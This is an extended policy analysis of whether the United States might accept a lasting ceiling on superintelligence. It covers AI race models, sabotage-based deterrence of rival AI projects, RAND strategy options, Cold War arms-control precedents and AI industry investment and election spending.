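The last danger is to the constitution. Even if the system obeyed orders, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have overwhelming power over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory over China would probably undermine the liberal democracy it is usually meant to protect.

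This argument could help justify a *permanent* ceiling, which makes sense only if the danger is lasting. Research might eventually solve the control problem, but it would not remove the other two dangers. A perfectly obedient superintelligence might alarm Beijing more than an unreliable one, and it would give more power to whoever commanded it. Katzke and Futerman do not argue for a permanent ceiling. They want an agreement not to pursue superintelligence, but they also write that states should prefer "slow and cooperative development".

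They think such an agreement could work because the race is a *trust dilemma*, another name for Jervis's stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If a state thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, so inspectors would not have to be perfect. The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to think its rival was more than 50% likely to hold back.

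Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would race anyway. Suppose American officials think they have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will build one. An official could share all of Katzke and Futerman's fears about AI and still choose to race because of a fairly modest distrust of China.

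Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tested the idea with a model in which each of two states either races, accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses. The result depends on four things: how far ahead the leader is, how much winning matters, how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad losing control would be. The model has four possible outcomes:

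- Both states fear catastrophe enough to pause, whatever the other does.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, and race if they don't.
- The leader pauses, but the follower sees a chance to overtake it and races.

A mutual race is most likely when the two states are nearly level, which is discouraging given how small the American lead has become. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", though they think it is growing as people take loss of control more seriously. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, so they have no obvious reason to understate that room. The pause in their model is also temporary. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a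 similar contest for RAND. According to a RAND newsletter, the race could be a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation becomes possible if both governments decide that the risks outweigh the benefits of being first.

The best reply to *The Manhattan Trap* is that the Trump administration mostly doesn't make the first assumption. Sacks and Krishnan define winning by market share, and the official documents describe a lead that never ends. Neither aim requires a machine that can disarm China. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the usual view in Washington is that the country should keep a general technological advantage, and they say it can do so without racing to superintelligence. That gives a believer in primacy a reason not to race, but not a reason to sign a ban on something he thinks is neither near nor decisive.

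The second assumption also fits primacy badly, because a state seeking primacy wants more than survival. The danger to the constitution may not deter the people making the decision, because a president who controlled a superintelligence would gain a great deal of power even if the country lost its checks and balances. The constitutional argument is more likely to persuade Congress, the courts and the states, which would lose power.

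### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat a rival's likely attack as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang seek to use the threat of such an attack to create stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang has since joined Meta.

They call their system *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. It works in three steps:

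1. If one state seems close to building superintelligence alone, its rivals fear that it will either dominate them or lose control of the system. Both would threaten their survival.
2. The rivals can stop the project before it succeeds, because advanced AI depends on large data centres that are vulnerable to attack. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres or their power supplies.
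3. Each state expects this response, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

Deterrence of this kind has advantages for a government that rejects global governance. It requires no treaty, world agency or trust in Beijing, and the United States could keep building the best AI its rivals would tolerate. But China and the United States could each sabotage the other's bid. The result is a balance of power, which a believer in primacy would accept only after concluding that dominance was out of reach.

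Critics doubt that the threat would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that deterrence requires a level of AI capability that rivals can detect early enough to intervene before anyone builds a system smarter than people. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals cannot reliably see each other's progress. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether its chips are running existing models for customers or training a dangerous new one. A better training method might leave no visible trace.

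*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that the threat is not credible and has no clear trigger. A president would have to attack a nuclear-armed country because of what its computers might soon be able to do, probably on poor intelligence. He might act too late if he waited for certainty, but acting early might start a war over an ordinary commercial model. The essay instead proposes mutual restraint and reassurance, and making society more resilient.

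RAND's commentary on the strategy, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), calls the threat "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because a state bidding for total power is the one behaving coercively. That is a fair answer to the moral complaint, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a particular data centre is part of such a bid.

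Even if the threat worked, deterrence would probably produce an unstable delay rather than a permanent ceiling. It lasts only while AI projects remain easy to find and damage, and every government has reasons to protect its own, if only from criminals and spies. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers made their projects resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and it considers a permanent halt implausible in any case. To make deterrence last, the two governments would have to agree to keep their data centres vulnerable and let each other check, which would require much of the trust that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

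Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to end with states developing more advanced AI under supervision. They reject a moratorium and do not want the standoff to last for decades. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario for how the world should handle superintelligence, includes a similar threat, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". It also delays superintelligence only until 2040, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders during the delay. An American government seeking primacy would therefore lose its lead in models without gaining a permanent ceiling.

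### A ceiling that keeps American advantages

Washington would find a ceiling easier to accept if the United States could stay ahead under it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research nonprofit Forethought, Parrack (2026) defends slowing frontier research while companies continue to deploy AI. Parrack argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, and that its lead of a few months in research matters less. Much of this reasoning would also apply to a permanent ceiling.

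If both countries had equally good models and could not improve them further, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. In Parrack's account, these copies could do more work across the economy and provide several AI defenders for every AI attacker China fielded. The advantage might be even larger if research continued. If China had one unit of computing power and the United States had nine, and each spent half a unit on research, China would have 0.5 units left for other uses and the United States 8.5, or 17 times as much.

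Parrack also thinks slowing down may cause little delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back weeks or months, and its AI agents have caused so many security problems that it has notified more than 100 organisations. A slower pace would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft, because China can take much of the American lead overnight if it can steal a model's weights.

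Other analysts make it easier to imagine primacy without ever more capable models. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the contest to a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to build AGI. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is a loose precedent, since it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members gave up the right to build them.

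Keeping the advantage in chips would also ease the problem of relative gains. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of catastrophe and a ceiling worth 60 to each country, China gained 42 more than the United States did from choosing the ceiling over racing. If the ceiling were instead worth 75 to the United States and 45 to China, the United States would gain 49 and China 61, a difference of only 12. An American government that gave full weight to that difference (a *k* of 1) would value the ceiling at 37 and the temporary pause at 24, so it would choose the ceiling.

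These invented figures assume that China could live with being permanently behind. Beijing might refuse for several reasons:

- Better methods can partly make up for having fewer chips. A ceiling would limit what China could gain from better methods but leave the American advantage in chips in place.
- The United States could tighten its export controls after China had accepted the ceiling.
- Chinese strategists want what they call "asymmetric strategic stability", which, as Katzke and Futerman explain, depends on the two powers remaining vulnerable to each other. A country with nine times as many AI systems might be able to threaten China's nuclear forces without superintelligence.

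Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that rivals would accept a large disadvantage. China could ask for more chips in return for accepting a ceiling, but every chip it gained would reduce the advantage that made the ceiling attractive to Washington. Some division of chips might satisfy both governments, particularly if both came to fear superintelligence more than they do now, but it would probably fall well short of American primacy.

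American officials have their own reason to hesitate over a permanent ceiling, because the United States might lose its advantage in chips. Parrack considers the possibility that export controls will fail, and that China will pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. The United States could correct either problem more easily during a pause than under a permanent ceiling, because it could speed up again.

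### RAND's freedom-of-action strategy

That ability to change course is central to RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). According to Clark, RAND thinks the United States should not settle on one plan because too much about AI is unknown. RAND recommends a strategy of "Freedom of Action", in which the country spends money now so that it can choose later. The aim is to secure American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with control over its future.

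RAND starts with seven possible strategies. Under *dominance*, the United States leads AI development and suppresses other countries' programmes. Under *co-development*, it builds superintelligence with a consortium that includes China. *Preparedness* relies on looser measures, such as voluntary commitments and incident reports. A *moratorium* is a verifiable global halt above set thresholds. RAND's version of *deterrence* is stricter than MAIM because the United States would both stop its own frontier development and threaten to destroy foreign programmes. *Acceleration* relies on markets and competition to make AI safe. If everything else fails, *continuity of society* would preserve some human settlements that could survive attacks by AI.

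The choice among them depends on five uncertainties:

| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for acceleration is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Building advanced AI is more attractive | Restrain or suppress it, or find other ways to protect civilisation |
| Can states cooperate on restraint? | Cooperative limits are possible | Limits would need more coercion |
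| Can one state gain a decisive advantage? | Acting alone may make sense, if the United States can stay dominant | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can governments suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence is possible | Some developers can continue while others stop |

A permanent ceiling makes most sense if people and superintelligence can never coexist and states can either cooperate or force each other to stop. RAND does not claim to know whether any of this is true. Its recommendations are investments that would be useful under several strategies:

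- safety research and tools that help people keep control over decisions;
- ways to monitor computing power, understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and verify possible agreements;
- national security institutions that are ready for advanced AI;
- better information and emergency plans for citizens, companies and governments.

The second item would help a government enforce a ceiling, but paying for verification tools doesn't commit anyone to using them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend neither trying to win the race nor restricting its pace, and one of their aims is to maximise leaders' long-term options.

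Suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers will find a reliable way to control superintelligence. On the earlier figures, racing is worth 80 if they do and −100 if they don't, while a permanent ceiling is worth 60 either way. Racing now, before anyone knows the answer, is worth −10 on average. If both countries pause and the United States decides once the answer is known, it will race if researchers have found a way and keep the limit if they haven't. That is worth (0.5 × 80) + (0.5 × 60) = 70, which is 10 more than the permanent ceiling. The extra 10 is the value of keeping the option to build, which a permanent ceiling would give up.

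This reasoning supports a pause much more strongly than it supports racing. It even supports an indefinite pause, provided someone can decide to end it. Researchers who study how to slow AI also expect to need a way to end a slowdown. According to Clark, one research agenda on pacing AI includes the question of how officials would tell whether a slowdown had served its purpose, failed or become obsolete. It also lists the difficulty of undoing a mistaken slowdown among the arguments against pacing.

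A government that wants to preserve its options could still choose a permanent limit if temporary ones were much more fragile. Keeping the option to build may make an agreement less stable, because each country knows that the other could resume and may prepare to do so. Suppose the pause has a chance *r* of collapsing into a race before researchers find the answer. The pause is then worth 70 × (1 − *r*) − 10 × *r*, or 70 − 80*r*. If a permanent ceiling would hold, it is better than the pause once *r* is above one in eight. The government would need evidence that the permanent limit was more stable, and a later president could still break it.

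Building superintelligence could be irreversible too. If people lost control of it, they would have no options left, so a government wary of irrevocable choices should be at least as wary of building superintelligence as of promising never to build it. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, another RAND paper, Cibralic (2026) uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everyone, such as the badness of suffering, and reasons that come from a person's role, such as an American official's duty to protect American power. Cibralic argues that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe should limit which strategies a government may choose, even to protect its own country's position.

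Clark thinks current American policy is closest to acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seat belts, headlights or brakes. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Action Plan includes some safety research and testing.

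## When has the United States accepted lasting limits on weapons it could build?

Since 1945 the United States has offered or accepted several limits, with no end date, on weapons it could build. It offered to give up the atomic bomb in 1946, promised in 1968 not to spread nuclear weapons, renounced biological weapons in 1969, and agreed in 1972 to build only a token defence against missiles. American leaders expected each limit to serve American power, and they usually kept what they valued most.

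### The Baruch Plan, 1946

On June 14, 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a new United Nations commission with an American plan for controlling them. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the raw materials, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share what it knew.

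The plan required controls to be in place before disarmament. Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it", and he left the timing of each stage to later negotiation. Until then, the United States could keep its bombs and build more. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the process would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up anything important. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through without losing much.

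Early in 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that it was in America's interest to lead the way to international control of atomic weapons before any other country had a bomb. They expected American pre-eminence to "wane with the passage of time", and thought atomic weapons worked best against countries with concentrated industry, such as the United States. But they knew of no inspection system that could guarantee compliance, and warned that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee".

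Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, advised Baruch not to accept any limit on bomb production until inspection methods had proved effective in tests. Truman broadly agreed, and refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that nobody else could arm against the United States, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

American officials disagreed about how long their nuclear lead would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed wartime science, had estimated three or four years, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said 20. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his associates preferred no deal to a less favourable one because they thought the United States would stay dominant for decades even without an agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first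 bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss how to check compliance. Neither side changed its position over the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The commission approved the American plan in December by 10 votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan had failed by early 1947. American terms may not have been the only obstacle. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

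The American planners found a partial answer to the fear that a permanent agreement might collapse. The Authority would have spread its plants across many countries, so that if a new race began, no state would have all of them on its territory. For AI, this would mean putting advanced data centres in China as well as the United States, and the United States would lose much of its advantage in chips.

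### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has lasted much longer, partly because it requires less of the United States. It lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States gave up the right to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, including its allies, or to help other countries build them. It had already dropped a plan for a NATO fleet carrying jointly controlled nuclear missiles after Moscow objected. But the United States kept its own arsenal, whose size the treaty did not limit, and kept control of the weapons it stationed in allied countries. Article VI requires members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament but sets no deadline.

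The treaty clearly served American power. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and each of them would have been harder for the United States to threaten or defeat. The Soviet Union also wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, so the two rivals could sponsor the treaty together during the Cold War.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from civilian plants to bombs. The United States voluntarily lets the agency inspect some of its civilian sites, but not its weapons plants. The treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Any member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced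 its withdrawal in 2003, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have accepted a permanent ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, including countries such as Germany and Japan that could probably have built them. The United States helped create that ban but exempted itself. The NPT is therefore good evidence that the United States will support permanent limits on other countries, but not that it would accept one on its own best technology.

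### Biological weapons, 1969 and 1972

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, regardless of what other countries did. He had ordered the first comprehensive review of the subject in more than 15 years, according to his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). His order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, covered both lethal biological weapons and those meant only to incapacitate people. The armed forces later destroyed their stockpile.

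The order allowed the United States to keep its defensive research, such as work on immunisation. It also allowed research into offensive uses of germs where scientists needed it to work out a defence.

Nixon said that the consequences of biological weapons were "massive, unpredictable", and possibly uncontrollable. An epidemic might spread to the attacker's own troops or to neutral countries. Biological weapons also added little strategically, because the United States could already deter or answer an attack with nuclear weapons. They were relatively cheap, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that it was not in the country's interest to pioneer a weapon of mass destruction that weaker countries could copy. Renouncing biological weapons helped to protect the value of the expensive weapons in which the United States was strong.

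State Department historians describe Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons as unilateral, though he hoped it would prepare the way for an international ban. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, and the United States ratified it in 1975. The convention has no expiry date, but it also has no inspectors. Trump's 2025 proposal to use AI to verify compliance was meant to fill that gap. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

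The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States did not restart its own programme. It could accept this limit because Soviet biological weapons did not take away its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

This is the closest American precedent for a permanent limit. The United States gave up a weapon it had already built, with no end date and without making its promise depend on its rival's, and the policy is still in force more than 50 years later.

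### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972

Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) shoot down incoming missiles. A country that could protect its cities with them might be tempted to attack first, because it could survive retaliation. Its rival would then have a reason to strike early in a crisis, or to build enough missiles to overwhelm the defence. The ABM Treaty reduced this danger by keeping both superpowers vulnerable. It allowed each country two defensive sites, later reduced to one site with 100 launchers, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

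Some American officials had a more competitive aim, as the historian John Maurer shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to build a dozen ABM sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress would not fund the full system soon. They began to support a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to whatever level Congress would fund for the United States.

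The following summer, the Senate seemed open to a larger system if it defended only missile fields. The Pentagon then wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, eventually decided that Moscow would accept only equal numbers.

Laird and Packard still preserved ways to get ahead later. The treaty let both countries test interceptors at agreed ranges and research more advanced systems. A complete ban would have been easier to check, since any test would have broken it, but the two men accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating to keep American testing. Officials at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff also insisted on a right to withdraw, which Soviet negotiators and Americans who wanted a lasting ban thought unnecessary. The clause let either side leave on six months' notice if its "supreme interests" were jeopardised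 (Dawn, *The ABM Treaty*).

Each side checked the other with its own satellites and sensors, and a joint commission handled complaints. The method worked at least once. American intelligence found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and six years later Moscow admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

By the late 1990s, anti-ballistic missile (ABM) technology had improved, and many conservatives wanted a defence against small missile powers such as North Korea. President Clinton tried to amend the ABM Treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001. The treaty, whose terms gave it "unlimited duration", ended the following June after almost 30 years.

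Maurer argues that those who had supported the treaty for competitive reasons got what they wanted, because it held back Soviet defences while American technology improved, and the United States left once it was ready to build. Supporters of a lasting ban saw the withdrawal as a betrayal. Some hawks had never liked the treaty. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter on the Reagan-era negotiator Paul Nitze, describes arms control sceptics who thought Nixon and Kissinger had given up a national defence while letting the Soviets cheat.

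### Arms control as a tool of rivalry

Maurer distinguishes between seeking stability and seeking advantage through arms control. People who want stability think certain weapons are dangerous whoever has them, so they tend to favour permanent limits. People who want advantage try to limit whatever helps the rival most, and regard agreements as temporary tools "to be concluded and discarded as convenient". An advocate of AI primacy has more in common with the second group, and might sign a treaty of unlimited duration without expecting it to last.

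Maurer's *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the United States sought military advantage through several agreements that looked even-handed. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only land-based ones and did not restrict the air- and sea-launched missiles in which the United States had an advantage. A 1991 treaty required the Soviet Union to dismantle half of its "heavy" long-range missiles, a type the United States did not have. Maurer thought American leaders should likewise ask how to tailor restrictions on AI so that they add to American military advantage.

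Three years later, Maurer (2021), in *Arms Control Among Rivals*, gave Washington more specific advice:

- It should avoid limiting technologies in which it has a decisive advantage.
- It should seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate.
- It should let rivals have the advantage in weapons it doesn't want to build.

Maurer was writing about military forces, but his advice is awkward for the AI primacy doctrine. The United States leads in models by only a few months, so it can compete but may not be able to dominate, which is the situation in which he recommends equal limits. Its advantage in chips is much larger, so by the same advice it should leave chips unlimited. An equal cap on model capability, with no cap on chips, would fit both points and resemble the kind of ceiling that Parrack's argument about American computing power could support.

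China might still accept such a deal if it gained a different advantage in return. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty gave the United States a 10-to-6 lead over Japan in battleship tonnage, but the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which strengthened Japan near home. The bargain did not last, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw.

In all these cases, American leaders accepted or offered an open-ended limit for one or more of three reasons: the weapon added little to American strength, the limit restricted other countries more than the United States, or they did not expect to win an equal race. It is uncertain whether any of these reasons would apply to superintelligence.

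### Would superintelligence add little to American strength?

One objection to the biological precedent is that superintelligence could be enormously useful in ways that germ weapons were not. A government might hope to use it to disarm an enemy, design medicines or make the whole economy grow faster. No large industry depended on germ weapons, so no company lost a market when Nixon renounced them.

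Even nuclear weapons may be a poor comparison for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point where more capability stops being useful. A government can accept a limit more easily when it already has enough weapons than when it would gain from every improvement.

The reply is that even a powerful weapon is of little use if its owner cannot control it. Nixon gave much the same reason for renouncing biological weapons, and Katzke and Futerman apply it to AI when they warn about loss of control.

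Since research might still solve the control problem, the reply supports a pause more strongly than a permanent ceiling. Nixon did not need to know whether scientists could ever make germs predictable, because nuclear weapons already served the same purpose. The United States would need a similar substitute for superintelligence, and the best candidate is controllable AI below the ceiling. If such systems could already plan military supplies, find software flaws and discover drugs, superintelligence would add less, though nobody knows how much less.

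Cheating would also matter more with superintelligence than it did with biological weapons. The United States remained safe when the Soviet Union secretly made biological weapons, so it could keep a unilateral promise for decades without inspectors. It might not remain safe if China secretly built a superintelligence.

Nixon's exception for defensive research would also be hard to copy. A laboratory can grow a small amount of a germ, test a vaccine against it, and then destroy the germ. To study a superintelligence directly, researchers would first have to build one, which the ceiling is supposed to prevent. An AI agreement could allow safety research only on weaker systems, which might leave governments unprepared if someone broke the ban.

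### Would a ceiling bind others more?

The NPT could exempt the United States because it already had nuclear weapons. Nobody has built superintelligence, so no country can keep one while others promise not to build it. Washington would presumably like an agreement that allowed only the United States to continue toward superintelligence, but that would not limit American AI, and China would have no reason to sign it. Soviet leaders refused to accept an American nuclear monopoly in 1946.

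An equal ceiling would end the United States' lead over China, but if the two countries enforced it together, it would also prevent any third country from overtaking either of them by building a superintelligence. The two rivals might cooperate for that reason, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Other countries would want something in return. NPT members without nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament, and some also had American protection. An AI treaty might have to offer other countries affordable access to models below the ceiling, which would suit an administration that wants the world to use American technology. But many governments resent the NPT's unequal terms and could object to two AI powers restricting everyone else while keeping most of the chips.

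### Would the race look unwinnable?

Laird and Packard turned to a strict ABM treaty because Congress would not pay for an equal race. AI companies raise most of their money from investors, so Congress has less control over them. A shortage of electricity, a financial crash or public opposition to data centres could still slow the United States. If these problems hurt it more than China, American officials might see a ceiling as a way to stop China from pulling ahead.

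A limit accepted for this reason might not last. Competitive-minded Americans found the ABM Treaty less attractive as soon as their country's prospects improved. Likewise, an administration that accepted an AI ceiling because the country was short of electricity might want to drop it after more power stations were built. Its successors would need another reason to keep the ceiling, such as a belief that superintelligence was dangerous in anyone's hands.

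In 1946 the Joint Chiefs expected the American atomic monopoly to end and wanted to use it to obtain controls while it lasted. The same reasoning would favour negotiating over AI now, when the United States may still be slightly ahead and has more to offer than it would later. But the government would have to admit that its lead will probably not last, which is difficult when its policy is to keep that lead.

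The country that is behind has to agree too, and the Soviet Union repeatedly rejected agreements that would have frozen the American advantage. Maurer notes that Moscow signed the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 only after catching up in atmospheric testing. The main missile agreements came in the 1970s, when the two arsenals were roughly equal in number. China might similarly find an AI agreement easier to accept once the American lead is gone.

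In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a race is most likely when two states are nearly level. The nuclear case may have been different because a small lead was worth little, whereas a small lead in AI might be worth far more. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither could win by getting slightly ahead.

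## Would the obstacle remain if the doctrine were dropped?

American presidents signed arms control treaties during the Cold War while still competing with Moscow. The next president, who takes office in January 2029, could likewise drop Trump's language of dominance and still compete hard with China, as President Biden did. Whether that would make a ceiling possible depends on how much of the resistance comes from the doctrine rather than from the rivalry, the money invested in AI and what voters want.

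### American policy before 2025

The aim of a lasting lead is older than Trump's second term. On September 16, 2022, Biden's national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, announced a change in export control policy (Sullivan, 2022). Earlier governments had used a "sliding scale", which required the United States to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Sullivan said it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

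Suppose American companies make fifth-generation chips and Washington lets China buy the third generation. Under a sliding scale, China could buy the fifth generation once American companies reached the seventh. Under Sullivan's approach, China would stay at the third, and the gap would grow from two generations to four.

Sullivan was talking about chips rather than AI models, but he listed AI among the computing technologies in which American leadership was a "national security imperative". A country short of advanced chips will also struggle to train the best models. He had learned from the sanctions on Russia that export controls could weaken an adversary over time as well as deny it technology.

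Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. It also barred Americans from helping to produce such chips in China without a licence. Those rules are the basis of the controls that Trump has alternately loosened and tightened.

Biden's October 24, 2024 national security memorandum on AI applied the aim to AI itself. It called for the United States to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use AI for national security, and to help build international rules for it. It also made foreign spying on American AI companies a top priority for the intelligence agencies. The day before, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, Sullivan (2024) had named "intense geopolitical competition" as one of the challenges behind Biden's economic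 policy.

Biden never proposed a limit on AI capability. His 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, but let them train models of any size. A successor who only restored Biden's policy would bring back supervision without limiting capability.

### What 2025 changed

Trump's return first changed the government's tone on AI risk. Biden's government had signed the Bletchley declaration on the dangers of frontier models, whereas Trump calls the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. A government that takes the danger seriously at least has a reason to consider limiting AI capabilities.

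The US attitude to international safety work changed more sharply. In March 2024 the United States sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which members adopted by consensus. That November it hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. Neither step was binding, but they gave officials from different countries some practice in agreeing on tests and definitions. Kratsios totally rejected global governance of AI less than a year after the San Francisco meeting.

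Trump also replaced compulsory reporting with voluntary testing, and his administration set out to override state AI laws. By late 2026, the June order and the White House accord had restored some regulation, though participation is still voluntary for companies.

All of this is easy to reverse, because Trump did it mostly by executive order. His successor could revoke his orders as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

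### Investment in better models

The investment would be harder to reverse. In June 2026 Transformer reported that Alphabet was raising $85 billion for data centres. Anthropic, then valued at $900 billion, had confidentially filed to go public. SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, was seeking $75 billion in its own share sale at a valuation of nearly $1.77 trillion, although much of that is for rockets and satellites.

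Investors who pay such prices are betting on future profits. Some of those profits could come from selling today's models more widely, which a ceiling would allow. Others depend on AI that can do far more work than it does now. A permanent ceiling would rule out the second kind and let cheaper competitors catch up with the leaders, whereas a pause only delays the profits.

This helps explain why heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September but not a ban. A slowdown that binds everyone keeps the leading companies ahead, much as a mutual pause would keep the United States ahead of China. Even their support for regulation has limits. Under OpenAI's policy blueprint, which Transformer summarised in June, the government would have to test the most capable models but could not "approve or block deployments".

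Labour unions, and perhaps eventually the government, also have something to lose. Unions, which want the construction jobs, helped defeat restrictions on data centres in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. Transformer also mentions reports that senior officials had discussed buying government stakes in the major AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax that would take half of those companies' stock to create a public wealth fund. If either plan went ahead, the government would own shares that a ceiling on AI might make less valuable. Sanders wants such a ceiling anyway, but a later Congress that relied on income from the shares might not want one.

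### Political spending

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, have fought over AI rules since 2025. Leading the Future wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Neither of these aims includes a limit on how capable AI can become.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

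*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate in New York City who had co-written the state's AI safety law. (Stan's figures for the race add up to about $23 million.) Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

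The networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, thought the companies had underestimated "how much the public despises the data center buildout".

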